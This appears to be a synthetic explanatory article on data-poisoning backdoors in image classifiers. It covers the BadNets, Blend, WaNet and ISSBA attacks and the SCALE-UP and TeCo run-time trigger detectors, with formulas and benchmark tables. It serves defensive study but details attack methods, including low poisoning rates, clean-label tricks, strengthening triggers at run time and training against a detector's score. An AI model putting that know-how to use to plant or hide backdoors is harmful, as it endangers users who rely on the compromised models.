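# Detecting backdoor triggers by testing whether a prediction survives scaling and corruption

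## Backdoored image classifiers and the task of catching a trigger at run time

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign", and a confidence for each label on the list. A backdoored classifier works normally unless the picture carries a trigger, a pattern or transformation that an attacker chose in advance. It then returns the attacker's target label, whatever the picture shows. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets*. In one test, they photographed a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and their backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

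Many defenders search for the backdoor in the training data or in the model. Input-level detection instead checks each picture for a trigger at run time. Since 2023, one family of detectors has done this by changing the picture or the model step by step and observing how the prediction responds. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) brightens the picture's pixels. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces TeCo, which adds noise and other corruptions to the picture. IBD-PSC, from 2024, enlarges the model's parameters and leaves the picture unchanged. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC flag a picture if its prediction is unusually hard to change. TeCo flags a picture if its label stays the same under some corruptions but changes quickly under others.

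### How a backdoor gets into a model

The usual way in is the training data. The attacker takes some training images, adds the trigger to each, changes their labels to the target label and puts them back. If $x$ is a clean image, $t$ the trigger and $m$ a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, the triggered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A mask that is 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere replaces the square and leaves the rest alone. A mask of 0.1 everywhere lays the trigger over the whole picture as a faint film.

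Whoever trains on this data then solves the following problem, in Guo and colleagues' notation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N_b}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{N_p}\mathcal{L}(f(x'_j;\theta),\,y_t)$$

Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the output of the model with parameters $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as that output moves away from the label in the dataset. The first sum is small when the model gives the $N_b$ clean images their correct labels $y_i$, and the second is small when it gives the $N_p$ triggered images the target label $y_t$. Liu and colleagues call this dual-target training, but the victim can train the model as usual, since the second sum arises only from the triggered images in the dataset. The poisoning rate is the share of triggered images in the dataset, $N_p/(N_b+N_p)$.

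In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, for example, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) backdoored a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. They stamped a black-and-white square of 3×3 pixels, covering nine of the 1,024 pixels, in the corner of a quarter of the training images and labelled all of those "deer". They then trained VGG-19, a common convolutional network, on this data. It labelled 91.9% of clean test images correctly and 100% of those with the square "deer".

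The attack works with far less than a quarter of the data. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced it on CIFAR-10 with about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000, a rate of 0.15%. So few are enough because a ship, a frog and a truck all labelled "deer" have little in common except the patch, so the patch is by far the easiest thing for the model to learn from them.

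The wrong labels also make the attack easier to notice, since anyone who looks through the data may see a ship labelled as a deer. Clean-label attacks avoid this by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Adding the trigger alone is ineffective, because the model can recognise a deer without using the patch. Even when Turner and colleagues poisoned 25% of the target class, the attack had a success rate above 50% for only one of the ten classes. They then perturbed the images slightly before adding the trigger, so that the content became hard to classify and the model had to rely on the trigger. When they removed the trigger from these images, the model's loss on them stayed high throughout training, which suggests that it was relying on the trigger.

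Clean-label attacks can now succeed with very few poisoned images. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached 95.72% attack success by adding a faint checkerboard pattern (a perturbation of 10 out of 255 brightness levels) to 20 CIFAR-10 images without changing their labels.

A good score on a validation set is no evidence that a model is free of a backdoor, because the set holds only clean images. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the backdoor raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases lowered it.

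Ten attacks recur in the experiments on these detectors. They differ mostly in what the trigger looks like, which matters a great deal for a test that alters pixels.

| Attack | Type | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | The same small patch on every triggered image |
| Blend | Faint overlay | A picture or noise pattern, mixed into the whole image |
| Label-Consistent | Clean-label | A patch, on target-class images made hard to classify |
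| Narcissus | Clean-label | A faint pattern that the attacker optimises in advance |
| WaNet | Warping | A slight distortion of the whole image, with no added pattern |
| ISSBA (also SSBA) | Invisible, per image | A hidden pattern, different for each image |
| IAD (input-aware) | Per image | A pattern that depends on the image it goes on |
| BATT | Rotation | The image itself, turned |
| TaCT | Source-specific | A trigger that works only on images from one class |
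| SRA | Parameter edit | Direct changes to the model's parameters, without poisoned data |

### What the defender can see

A defender with hard-label black-box access, the most limited kind, can submit an image and see only the predicted label. Some services also return confidences, which give finer information because the confidence in a label can fall from 0.99 to 0.60 without the label changing. A defender with white-box access can read and modify the model's parameters, as IBD-PSC requires. At any level of access, a defender may or may not have clean images to compare against.

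Small differences in what a defender has access to determine which detectors they can use. STRIP, an earlier detector that overlays other images on the input and measures how random the prediction becomes, needs both confidences and clean images. Liu and colleagues designed TeCo to use only labels and no clean images. Guo and colleagues also use only labels, and test one version of their detector without clean images and another with 100 per class. Requiring a detector to work without clean images is strict by the field's standards. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defence and described access to a clean hold-out set as a standard assumption.

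Defenders often have no choice but to work with such limited access to the model. They may be using an online service whose model another company trained on data from somewhere else. Gu and colleagues describe two earlier points at which trust can fail. A user may outsource training to a dishonest party, or may download a backdoored model and adapt it to a new task. In both cases the user ends up with the parameters, and can at least prune or retrain the network. A customer of a prediction service can do neither and cannot inspect the training data, but does control which images to send. That is why Guo and colleagues compare input-level detection to a firewall, and why Liu and colleagues call it a last line of defence.

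Run-time detection is also a limited defence, because the backdoor stays in the model and any triggered image the detector misses will still activate it. The check runs on every input, and the great majority are harmless, so its speed and false alarms matter.

### How to score an attack and a detector

The measure of an attack is its attack success rate, which Turner and colleagues define as

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\right],$$

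where $T$ adds the trigger and $y$ is the true label. The condition on the right leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them deer, and the target label is "deer". The attacker adds the trigger to the other 9,000, and the model calls 8,910 of them deer. The attack success rate is 99%.

A detector gives each input a suspicion score, and the defender flags everything above a threshold. For example, four triggered inputs might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five clean ones 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.45, the defender flags three triggered inputs and two clean ones.

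- The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged: 2/5, or 40%.
- F1 combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that really are triggered, here 3/5) with recall (the share of triggered inputs that the defender flags, here 3/4). It is their harmonic mean, $2\times0.6\times0.75/(0.6+0.75)\approx0.67$.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs here, and the triggered input scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

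Papers in this area report AUROC most prominently, but it is easy to overinterpret because it averages over all thresholds, including ones no one would use. F1 can also mislead, because it depends on how common triggered inputs are in the test set. A detector that catches 95% of triggered inputs with a 5% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.95 on a test set that is half triggered and half clean. If the same detector screens inputs to a service where one in a thousand carries a trigger, then out of 100,000 inputs it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are real, and its F1 drops to about 0.04.

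What counts as a miss is also somewhat ambiguous. When the poisoning rate is low, the model may still label many triggered images correctly, and a detector does no harm by passing them. Guo and colleagues therefore report two results for their experiments with low poisoning rates, one for all triggered images and one for only those that fooled the model.

### Strengthening the trigger

Attackers noticed early that they could use a stronger trigger at run time than in training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced the Blend attack in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They poisoned a face-recognition model with 115 images, each mixed with a random pattern at a strength of 0.2. At run time, the attack succeeded 1.83% of the time with the same pattern at strength 0.1, 53.74% at 0.2, and 97.43% at 0.5.

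Turner and colleagues saw the same thing with a patch. They trained with a version that shifted pixel values by only 16 levels out of 255, then attacked with the pattern at full strength. Wherever the faint patch had worked more than 20% of the time, the full one worked essentially always. In *Narcissus* (2022), the attacker routinely magnifies the trigger, for example threefold, before using it. The reasoning is that someone may inspect the training images, while run-time images get much less scrutiny.

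In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present, and multiplied the input weights of those neurons by ten. After the network was retrained on Swedish signs, its accuracy on triggered images was 49.7%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication. Accuracy on clean images fell much less, from 74.9% to 71.3%.

Guo and colleagues cite a small experiment as their starting point. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, a shorter version of their 2020 paper, trained CIFAR-10 models with a 3×3 trigger patch of black and grey pixels, where the grey had a value of 128 out of 255. They then left the patch in place and varied the grey. The attack success rate fell sharply as they darkened it but barely moved as they brightened it. Black pixels have the value 0 and stay at 0 when multiplied,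 so raising the grey from 128 to 255 amounts to multiplying the whole patch by about two.

This is weak evidence for a general rule because it covers only one patch on one dataset with two network architectures. The researchers also warned that they could not describe the exact relationship between a trigger's appearance and its success. The result may not apply to WaNet or BATT, whose triggers are warps and rotations and have no pixels of their own to brighten.

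The paper's main point was that triggers are fragile. Moving the patch by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. The proposed defence was therefore to transform every picture before classifying it. Shrinking the image by four pixels and padding the edges brought the success rates of three different attacks below 5%. But an attacker who applied the same kinds of transformation to the poisoned images during training got the success rate back above 90%.

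If moving the trigger breaks the backdoor, the defender can transform the picture and trust the new label. If the backdoor still works when the trigger is brightened, the defender might be able to detect the trigger because the label stays the same. But the defender does not know which nine pixels to brighten, or whether there are any, so they can only multiply the pixel values of the whole picture.

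## Early 2023: brightening the image and watching the label (SCALE-UP)

Multiplying an image's pixel values brightens both the trigger and the rest of the image. This helps a defender only if the model responds differently to the trigger than to the rest, so Guo and colleagues tested whether it does before building a detector on that difference.

### Confidence as the picture gets brighter

The researchers trained backdoored classifiers on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network. One had a BadNets backdoor, whose trigger was a 4×4 square of random pixels, and another had an ISSBA backdoor. Both attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. The researchers then multiplied all the pixel values of each test image, which ranged from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by larger and larger numbers and set any result above 1 to 1. At each step they recorded the model's confidence in the label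 it had given the original image.

The average confidence fell for clean images as the multiplier grew but stayed fairly level for triggered images. Guo and colleagues named this scaled prediction consistency.

They also put both kinds of image through a model without a backdoor, and its confidence fell for both. The stability therefore has to come from something the backdoored model learned. If a patch or a hidden pattern simply made an overexposed picture easier to recognise, the ordinary model would have stayed confident on the triggered images too.

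The BadNets result is roughly what one would expect, since Li and colleagues had brightened their patch without weakening the attack. The ISSBA result is more surprising because the attack's trigger is invisible, covers the whole image and differs from image to image. Guo and colleagues later repeated the measurement with VGG-19 on Tiny ImageNet, which contains 64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. In every case they tried, confidence fell much faster for clean images than for triggered ones. They also offer a theorem to explain the effect when the training data contains nearly as many triggered images as clean ones.

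### The algorithm

A defender with hard-label access cannot see confidences, so SCALE-UP counts labels instead. Let $C(x)$ be the label that the model gives image $x$, and let $\mathcal{S}$ be a set of multipliers, for which Guo and colleagues suggest $\{3, 5, 7, 9, 11\}$. The scaled prediction consistency of the image is

$$SPC(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbb{I}\{C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\},$$

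where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ. In practice the defender does the following:

1. Submit the image and note its label.
2. Make five copies, multiply their pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and clip each result to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Submit the copies and count how many get the original label.
4. Divide by five, and flag the image if the result is above a chosen threshold $T$.

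These multipliers are large enough to overexpose every copy badly. A factor of 3 already turns any pixel above one third (85 on the usual scale of 0 to 255) fully white, and larger factors don't change it further. At a factor of 11, only pixels below one eleventh (about 23 out of 255) are not yet white. The copies therefore differ mainly in how much of the darkest part of the picture is still visible.

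One example is a greyscale "frog" image with four pixels. The trigger replaces the last two with a black pixel and a mid-grey pixel. The pixel values in the table follow from the multiplication, but the labels are illustrative.

| Factor | Clean pixels | Label | Triggered pixels | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80 | frog | 0.05, 0.20, 0, 0.50 | deer |
| 3 | 0.15, 0.60, 1, 1 | frog | 0.15, 0.60, 0, 1 | deer |
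| 5 | 0.25, 1, 1, 1 | bird | 0.25, 1, 0, 1 | deer |
| 7 | 0.35, 1, 1, 1 | airplane | 0.35, 1, 0, 1 | deer |
| 9 | 0.45, 1, 1, 1 | airplane | 0.45, 1, 0, 1 | deer |
| 11 | 0.55, 1, 1, 1 | airplane | 0.55, 1, 0, 1 | airplane |

One of the five copies of the clean image keeps the label "frog", so the clean image has an SPC of 0.2. Four of the five copies of the triggered image keep the label "deer", so the triggered image has an SPC of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the defender flags only the triggered image.

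The trigger in this example stops changing at a factor of 3. Its black pixel stays black and its grey pixel has become white, so the patch has more contrast than before. The clean picture loses the difference between its two brightest pixels at 3, and by 5 only its darkest pixel still stands out. A patch made only of bright pixels would survive scaling less well, since it can disappear into the white around it.

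### A score with six possible values

With five copies, the SPC can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so many inputs tie and the defender has few thresholds to choose from. If more than 1% of clean images score 1, no threshold can keep the false positive rate at 1% and still flag any input, because nothing scores above 1.

*IDEA* (2026) reports this problem in GUI agents, AI systems that operate a computer through its screen. The researchers adapted SCALE-UP to these agents and used 1,000 clean steps to set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. For every agent they attacked, the threshold equaled the maximum score, so the detector never raised an alarm. An agent choosing actions differs greatly from a classifier choosing among ten labels, but the same arithmetic applies to any score built from a few yes-or-no answers.

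More copies give a finer score. Guo and colleagues found that performance on Tiny ImageNet improved as they increased $n$, and was best for most attacks once $n$ reached about 11. Their appendix describes $n$ as the number of multipliers, although elsewhere in the paper it is the multiplier itself. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) used every whole number from 2 to 12 as a multiplier, which gives eleven copies and twelve possible scores. They found that under BadNets, the scores of both clean and triggered images still varied widely around their averages, and they also objected that the defender has to choose the threshold by hand.

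### Correcting for classes that are naturally stable

Clean images from some classes keep their label under brightening much more often than those from others. Guo and colleagues saw this under BadNets, Label-Consistent and ISSBA attacks. A single threshold for all classes therefore produces many false alarms in classes whose clean images tend to keep their label.

The second version of SCALE-UP corrects for this using clean images the defender already has. For each class $i$, the defender computes the SPC of these images and takes the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The defender then compares a new image's SPC with the values for the class the model predicts, $\hat{y}$. Performance on Tiny ImageNet improved with the number of clean images and levelled off at about 100 per class. At that rate, CIFAR-10 requires 1,000 images and Tiny ImageNet, with its 200 classes, requires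 20,000.

The usual way to make such a correction is to subtract the mean and divide the result by the standard deviation:

$$\frac{SPC(x)-\mu_{\hat{y}}}{\sigma_{\hat{y}}}.$$

The formula printed in the paper is different:

$$NSPC(x)=SPC(x)-\frac{\mu_{\hat{y}}}{\sigma_{\hat{y}}}.$$

The usual formula and the printed one can rank images in opposite orders. Suppose clean trucks have a mean SPC of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and clean frogs have a mean of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. An SPC of 0.8 is then normal for a truck but extremely high for a frog. The usual formula correctly gives the frog a higher score, 12 compared with 0.67 for the truck. The printed formula gives −3.2 for the frog and −1.2 for the truck, so the frog appears less suspicious.

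The printed formula is not enough to reproduce Guo and colleagues' normalised scores. They say they "automatically balance" the two terms to bring them to the same level, but they do not give the rule. A missing pair of brackets would be the obvious explanation for the printed formula, except that the usual formula would need no balancing.

The correction helped only slightly in tests with ResNet, raising the average AUROC over six attacks from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet. It helped more with VGG-19 on Tiny ImageNet, where the average rose from 0.868 to 0.887 and the AUROC for ISSBA rose from 0.767 to 0.836.

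Normalising by class also has a limitation. A successful trigger gives an image the target label, so the defender compares it with clean images of the target class. If the model labels both a real deer and a triggered frog "deer", and both have an SPC of 1, the correction shifts both scores by the same amount and they still tie.

This matters because the target class seems to be especially stable. In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran the version with clean images on CIFAR-10 and counted false alarms by class. Under BadNets, it flagged 72.74% of clean images from the target class and 29.00% of those from other classes. Under ISSBA, the figures were 93.93% and 20.70%. In all eight attacks they tried, the rate for the target class was more than twice the rate for other classes.

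### Results on six attacks

Guo and colleagues tested SCALE-UP on six attacks: BadNets, Label-Consistent, WaNet, ISSBA, PhysicalBA and TUAP. PhysicalBA is the patch attack in which Li and colleagues randomly transformed the poisoned images during training. TUAP is a clean-label attack whose trigger is a faint, optimised pattern over the whole image. Guo and colleagues implemented all six with *BackdoorBox*, an open-source toolbox by Li, Ya and colleagues (2023).

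The table gives the AUROC of the version that needs no clean images, next to that of STRIP.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet: SCALE-UP | STRIP | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet: SCALE-UP | STRIP | Tiny ImageNet, VGG-19: SCALE-UP | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.989 | 0.936 | 0.959 | 0.936 | 0.941 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.947 | 0.941 | 0.904 | 0.939 | 0.846 | 0.908 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.959 | 0.907 | 0.941 |
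| TUAP | 0.816 | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.638 | 0.858 | 0.576 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.475 | 0.943 | 0.501 | 0.893 | 0.521 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.498 | 0.948 | 0.471 | 0.767 | 0.489 |
| Average | 0.928 | 0.758 | 0.905 | 0.745 | 0.868 | 0.729 |

On the three patch attacks, STRIP did slightly better in eight of the nine comparisons, though it also needs confidences and clean images. SCALE-UP's advantage came entirely from the other three attacks. STRIP performed at about chance on WaNet and ISSBA, presumably because laying another picture over the image destroys a slight warp or a hidden pattern.

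The WaNet result is also the hardest to explain from the experiments that led to SCALE-UP. WaNet warps the image and adds no pixels that scaling could brighten, and Guo and colleagues' initial experiments covered only BadNets and ISSBA. The result has also proved hard to reproduce. Hou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.672 for SCALE-UP against WaNet on CIFAR-10, using a smaller ResNet and another implementation of the detector.

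The two studies trained their backdoored models differently. Guo and colleagues used no data augmentation (the random flips and crops that normally keep a network from memorising its training images) for any attack except PhysicalBA, so as to show the properties of each attack more clearly. Hou and colleagues did use it, which may have made their backdoors less rigid and harder to detect, but neither study isolates its effect.

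Guo and colleagues also compared three other detectors. The best was DeepSweep, which applies a series of image transformations and averaged 0.802 on CIFAR-10 and 0.799 on Tiny ImageNet. They left out its usual step of retraining the model, which a black-box defender cannot do. ShrinkPad (the shrink-and-pad defence from Li and colleagues) and a detector that looks for traces of a trigger in the image's frequencies both averaged about 0.74. But these two beat SCALE-UP on TUAP, the attack that SCALE-UP detected least well with ResNet. On Tiny ImageNet, ShrinkPad scored 0.866 against TUAP, the frequency detector 0.837 and SCALE-UP 0.763.

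SCALE-UP also worked well against variations of the attack. Its AUROC stayed above 0.93 for every trigger size tested with BadNets and PhysicalBA on Tiny ImageNet. The AUROC fell somewhat when backdoors targeted several labels of a CIFAR-10 model, but was still at least 0.883 when every label was a target. A trigger that works only on images from one class reduced STRIP's AUROC to 0.617 on CIFAR-10, while SCALE-UP's was 0.971.

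These AUROCs don't give the rate of false alarms at a threshold someone would use in practice. *RPP* (2026) reports that rate for SCALE-UP on class-balanced data. SCALE-UP caught all of the BadNets images but also flagged 19.3% of the clean ones. For WaNet, it caught 84.2% and flagged 19.9% of the clean images. Blocking about one clean image in five would make the filter unusable for most services, even though an AUROC of 0.97 sounds close to perfect.

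The test is fast. Guo and colleagues found it about 5% slower than ordinary classification, and only ShrinkPad was faster. They measured this by sending all the copies to the model as one batch, which a graphics processor with spare capacity can handle in little more time than a single image. The model still has to classify six images instead of one, so the delay would be much longer on a busy server, and a customer who pays per prediction would pay six times as much.

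### Adding noise instead

Guo and colleagues tested whether triggered images keep their label under any kind of disturbance or only under brightening. They replaced the brightened copies with copies that had increasing amounts of random noise, and left the rest of the detector unchanged.

With noise in place of brightening, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 dropped from 0.928 to 0.724, but the drop varied widely by attack. Noise worked about as well as brightening for PhysicalBA (0.976 against 0.969) and nearly as well for BadNets (0.939 against 0.971). On Tiny ImageNet, it worked slightly better for BadNets (0.951 against 0.936). For WaNet, the AUROC fell to 0.497, which is about chance. For ISSBA, it fell to 0.421, which means that triggered images lost their label somewhat more easily than clean ones.

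The noise version still performed poorly with clean images, averaging 0.729 on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the paper reports an average of 0.706 both with and without clean images, but its individual results average 0.715 and 0.699.

So general robustness could explain the results on patches, but it cannot explain how SCALE-UP detects WaNet and ISSBA. Guo and colleagues suspect that noise easily destroys the features left by invisible triggers that cover the whole image. They have no theory of why brightening doesn't destroy those features too.

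Earlier work had found that WaNet and ISSBA make CIFAR-10 models unusually sensitive to noisy or unfamiliar images, which could reveal the backdoor. For the noise experiment and the version of SCALE-UP that uses clean images, the researchers therefore trained the models with some added poisoned images aimed at other labels, so that the models would respond to noise much as clean models do. This could have made noise less informative for WaNet and ISSBA, the two attacks where it failed.

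The fairest comparison is between the two versions with clean images, since the special training applied to both. Brightening averaged 0.933 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.729 for noise, and scored 0.925 on WaNet, compared with 0.432 for noise. The gap is as large as before, so brightening still worked on models whose response to noise had become ordinary. It remains unknown how noise would have done on WaNet and ISSBA models without the special training.

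### Where the authors expect it to fail

Guo and colleagues give two limits. First, the model must overfit the trigger, which means learning its link to the target label so thoroughly that the link survives heavy distortion. They warn that detection may get much worse if the attack succeeds only some of the time. Their main tests favoured the method because they used poisoning rates of 5–10% and had attack success rates above 97%. A weaker backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can submit many pictures and needs only one to get through.

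The second limit is that the test may fail on simple datasets. SCALE-UP gives two examples, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes). It suggests that when clean images are this uniform, a model may overfit them too, so that they also keep their label when brightened. MNIST probably has a more direct cause as well, because its digits are white strokes on a black background, and multiplication leaves both black and white unchanged. The weakness on GTSRB is more worrying in practice, since a misread traffic sign is the standard example of the harm a backdoor could do.

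They also hoped to extend the method to other kinds of data, including audio. *STEP* (2026) has since tried it on audio backdoors and measured an AUROC between 49.99% and 50.05% for every attack. *STEP* attributes this to a difference in how inputs are normalised: multiplying the input amplifies the trigger in image models that normalise every picture with the same fixed numbers, but this does not carry over to sound. An audio model that adjusts each recording to a standard loudness would undo the multiplication before the sound reached the network. Every copy would then keep its label, every input would score 1, and the AUROC would be almost exactly 50%.

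## 2023: corrupting the image and recording when the label changes (TeCo)

In Guo and colleagues' tests, brightening images exposed WaNet triggers but adding noise did not. TeCo, published by Liu and colleagues the same year, uses such differences to detect triggers. It corrupts the image in many ways and measures how much the label's robustness varies across the types of corruption.

### How the label responds to 15 kinds of damage

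Hendrycks and Dietterich published a set of 15 image corruptions in 2019 to test how accurate ordinary classifiers remain on degraded images. The set includes noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Liu and colleagues applied every corruption at every severity to their test images and gave the results to models backdoored by five attacks. They measured the share of clean images that the models still labelled correctly and the share of triggered images that still received the target label.

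Accuracy on clean images fell at a similar rate under most of the corruptions. The attack success rate depended much more on the corruption. With the input-aware attack, for example, the backdoor was very robust to some corruptions and broke quickly under others. Liu and colleagues call the similarity across corruptions "corruption robustness consistency." It is high for clean images and low for triggered ones, and they attribute the difference to backdoor training, which ties the target label to the trigger alone.

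Li and colleagues had used the fragility of triggers in 2020, but they relied on one transformation to break the backdoor and did not compare the model's predictions for an image under several transformations.

### The algorithm

The measurements above are averages over thousands of images, but a run-time detector has to judge one image at a time. TeCo therefore records when that image's label changes:

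1. Submit the image and note its label.
2. Apply the first corruption at severity 1 and submit the result. If the label is the same, try severity 2, and continue up to 5.
3. Write down the lowest severity that changed the label, or 6 if none did.
4. Do the same for the other 14 corruptions.
5. Take the standard deviation of the 15 numbers, and flag the image if it is above a threshold $\gamma$.

If $L_k$ is the number recorded for corruption $k$ and $\bar{L}$ is the average of all 15, the score is

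$$TeCo(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}(L_k-\bar{L})^2}.$$

The defender compares each new label with the model's first answer, so the defender does not need to know the image's true label. The table gives four invented examples.

| Image | Severity at which the label changes | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, typical | 2 for five corruptions, 3 for five, 4 for five | 3.0 | 0.82 |
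| Triggered, typical | 6 for nine corruptions, 1 for six | 4.0 | 2.45 |
| Triggered, very robust trigger | 6 for all fifteen | 6.0 | 0 |
| Clean, unaffected by four corruptions | 2 for eleven corruptions, 6 for four | 3.1 | 1.77 |

The typical triggered image scores close to the maximum of about 2.49. An image reaches the maximum when its label changes immediately under seven or eight of the corruptions and never changes under the others. The score is also much finer-grained than SCALE-UP's, which has only six possible values.

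### Uneven is not the same as stable

The third image in the table keeps its label through all 75 corrupted copies. A stability test would flag it, but TeCo gives it the lowest possible score, 0, and passes it as clean, because the standard deviation measures only how far the 15 numbers are from their average, not how high the average is. An image that loses its label immediately under every corruption also scores 0.

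An attacker could try to exploit this by corrupting images during training to make the trigger robust to every corruption, much as Li and colleagues had restored their attack by training on transformed images. Liu and colleagues tested this on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, with BadNets, Blend and SSBA. TeCo's AUROC still averaged 0.90, compared with 0.93 without the corrupted training images. Ordinary augmentation did not make the triggers robust enough to escape detection, although training directly against TeCo's score was more effective.

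The fourth image shows the opposite error. It is clean, but it gets a high score because the model happens to be robust to four of the corruptions. The risk of this error depends partly on how Hendrycks and Dietterich set their severity scales. TeCo treats severity 3 of fog and severity 3 of noise as equally damaging. If one is much milder than the other for a given model, the severities at which the label changes will be uneven for clean images too.

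TeCo ignores the average, which helps on simple datasets such as GTSRB, where clean images may also be very stable. SCALE-UP may flag these images, but TeCo doesn't as long as they are stable under all the corruptions. TeCo's average AUROC on GTSRB was 0.940 with both models Liu and colleagues tried.

### Noise contributes the most

Liu and colleagues divided the corruptions into four groups and measured the average AUROC with each group alone and with each group left out. Using all 15 corruptions gave an average AUROC of 0.945.

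| Group | Corruptions | AUROC with only this group | AUROC without this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | 0.780 | 0.771 |
| Blur | Defocus, glass, motion, zoom | 0.661 | 0.935 |
| Weather and light | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | 0.637 | 0.923 |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | 0.536 | 0.938 |

They conclude that a wide variety of corruptions is important, but their results suggest that noise matters most. Leaving out noise lowered the score by 0.17, while leaving out any other group of corruptions lowered it by at most about 0.02. Every pair of groups that included noise scored at least 0.900, and no pair without it scored above 0.756. Noise alone was not enough, so most of the signal seems to come from comparing an image's response to noise with its response to another kind of corruption. This fits Guo and colleagues'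 finding that noise destroyed WaNet and ISSBA triggers that had survived brightening.

Liu and colleagues also tried four other measures of spread in place of the standard deviation. The mean deviation did equally well (0.945), and the range (0.912) and the coefficient of variation (0.895) did somewhat worse. The quartile deviation scored only 0.708. It ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the numbers, so it misses an image that behaves differently under only three of the 15 corruptions. The noise group has exactly three, so if a trigger survived everything except noise, the standard deviation would be 2 and the quartile deviation 0.

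### Results on seven attacks

Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on seven attacks: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, SSBA, the input-aware attack, the low-frequency attack and LIRA. The low-frequency attack uses a smooth trigger designed to evade detectors that inspect an image's frequencies. LIRA learns an invisible trigger that differs from image to image. Each attack poisoned 10% of the training data, so the backdoors were strong.

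The five datasets were CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet200 (224×224-pixel photographs in 200 classes). For each dataset, the researchers used one convolutional network and one vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. The low-frequency attack required too much computation to run on ImageNet200, which left 68 combinations.

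The table gives AUROCs averaged over the attacks and TeCo's worst result in each row. Guo and colleagues had also compared SCALE-UP with the type of frequency detector in the table.

| Dataset | Model | TeCo | TeCo's worst attack | Frequency detector | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18 | 0.918 | SSBA, 0.868 | 0.888 | 0.584 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileViT | 0.876 | BadNets, 0.682 | 0.882 | 0.554 |
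| GTSRB | PreActResNet18 | 0.940 | BadNets, 0.869 | 0.784 | 0.690 |
| GTSRB | MobileViT | 0.940 | Input-aware, 0.847 | 0.826 | 0.667 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18 | 0.920 | Low-frequency, 0.834 | 0.865 | 0.656 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileViT | 0.944 | WaNet, 0.898 | 0.873 | 0.702 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PreActResNet18 | 0.969 | WaNet, 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.741 |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileViT | 0.974 | LIRA, 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.717 |
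| ImageNet200 | WideResNet101-2 | 0.966 | SSBA, 0.922 | 0.830 | 0.724 |
| ImageNet200 | Swin Transformer | 0.985 | BadNets and Blend, 0.978 | 0.825 | 0.885 |

TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.943 overall and varied little from attack to attack, with an average standard deviation of 0.036, about a fifth of the frequency detector's. This consistency is TeCo's main advantage, because the frequency detector often did better on individual attacks. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, the frequency detector beat TeCo on four of the seven attacks. But it was close to chance on WaNet in most settings, while TeCo never scored below 0.888 on that attack. The frequency detector also needed the whole clean training set, and STRIP needed 100 clean images.

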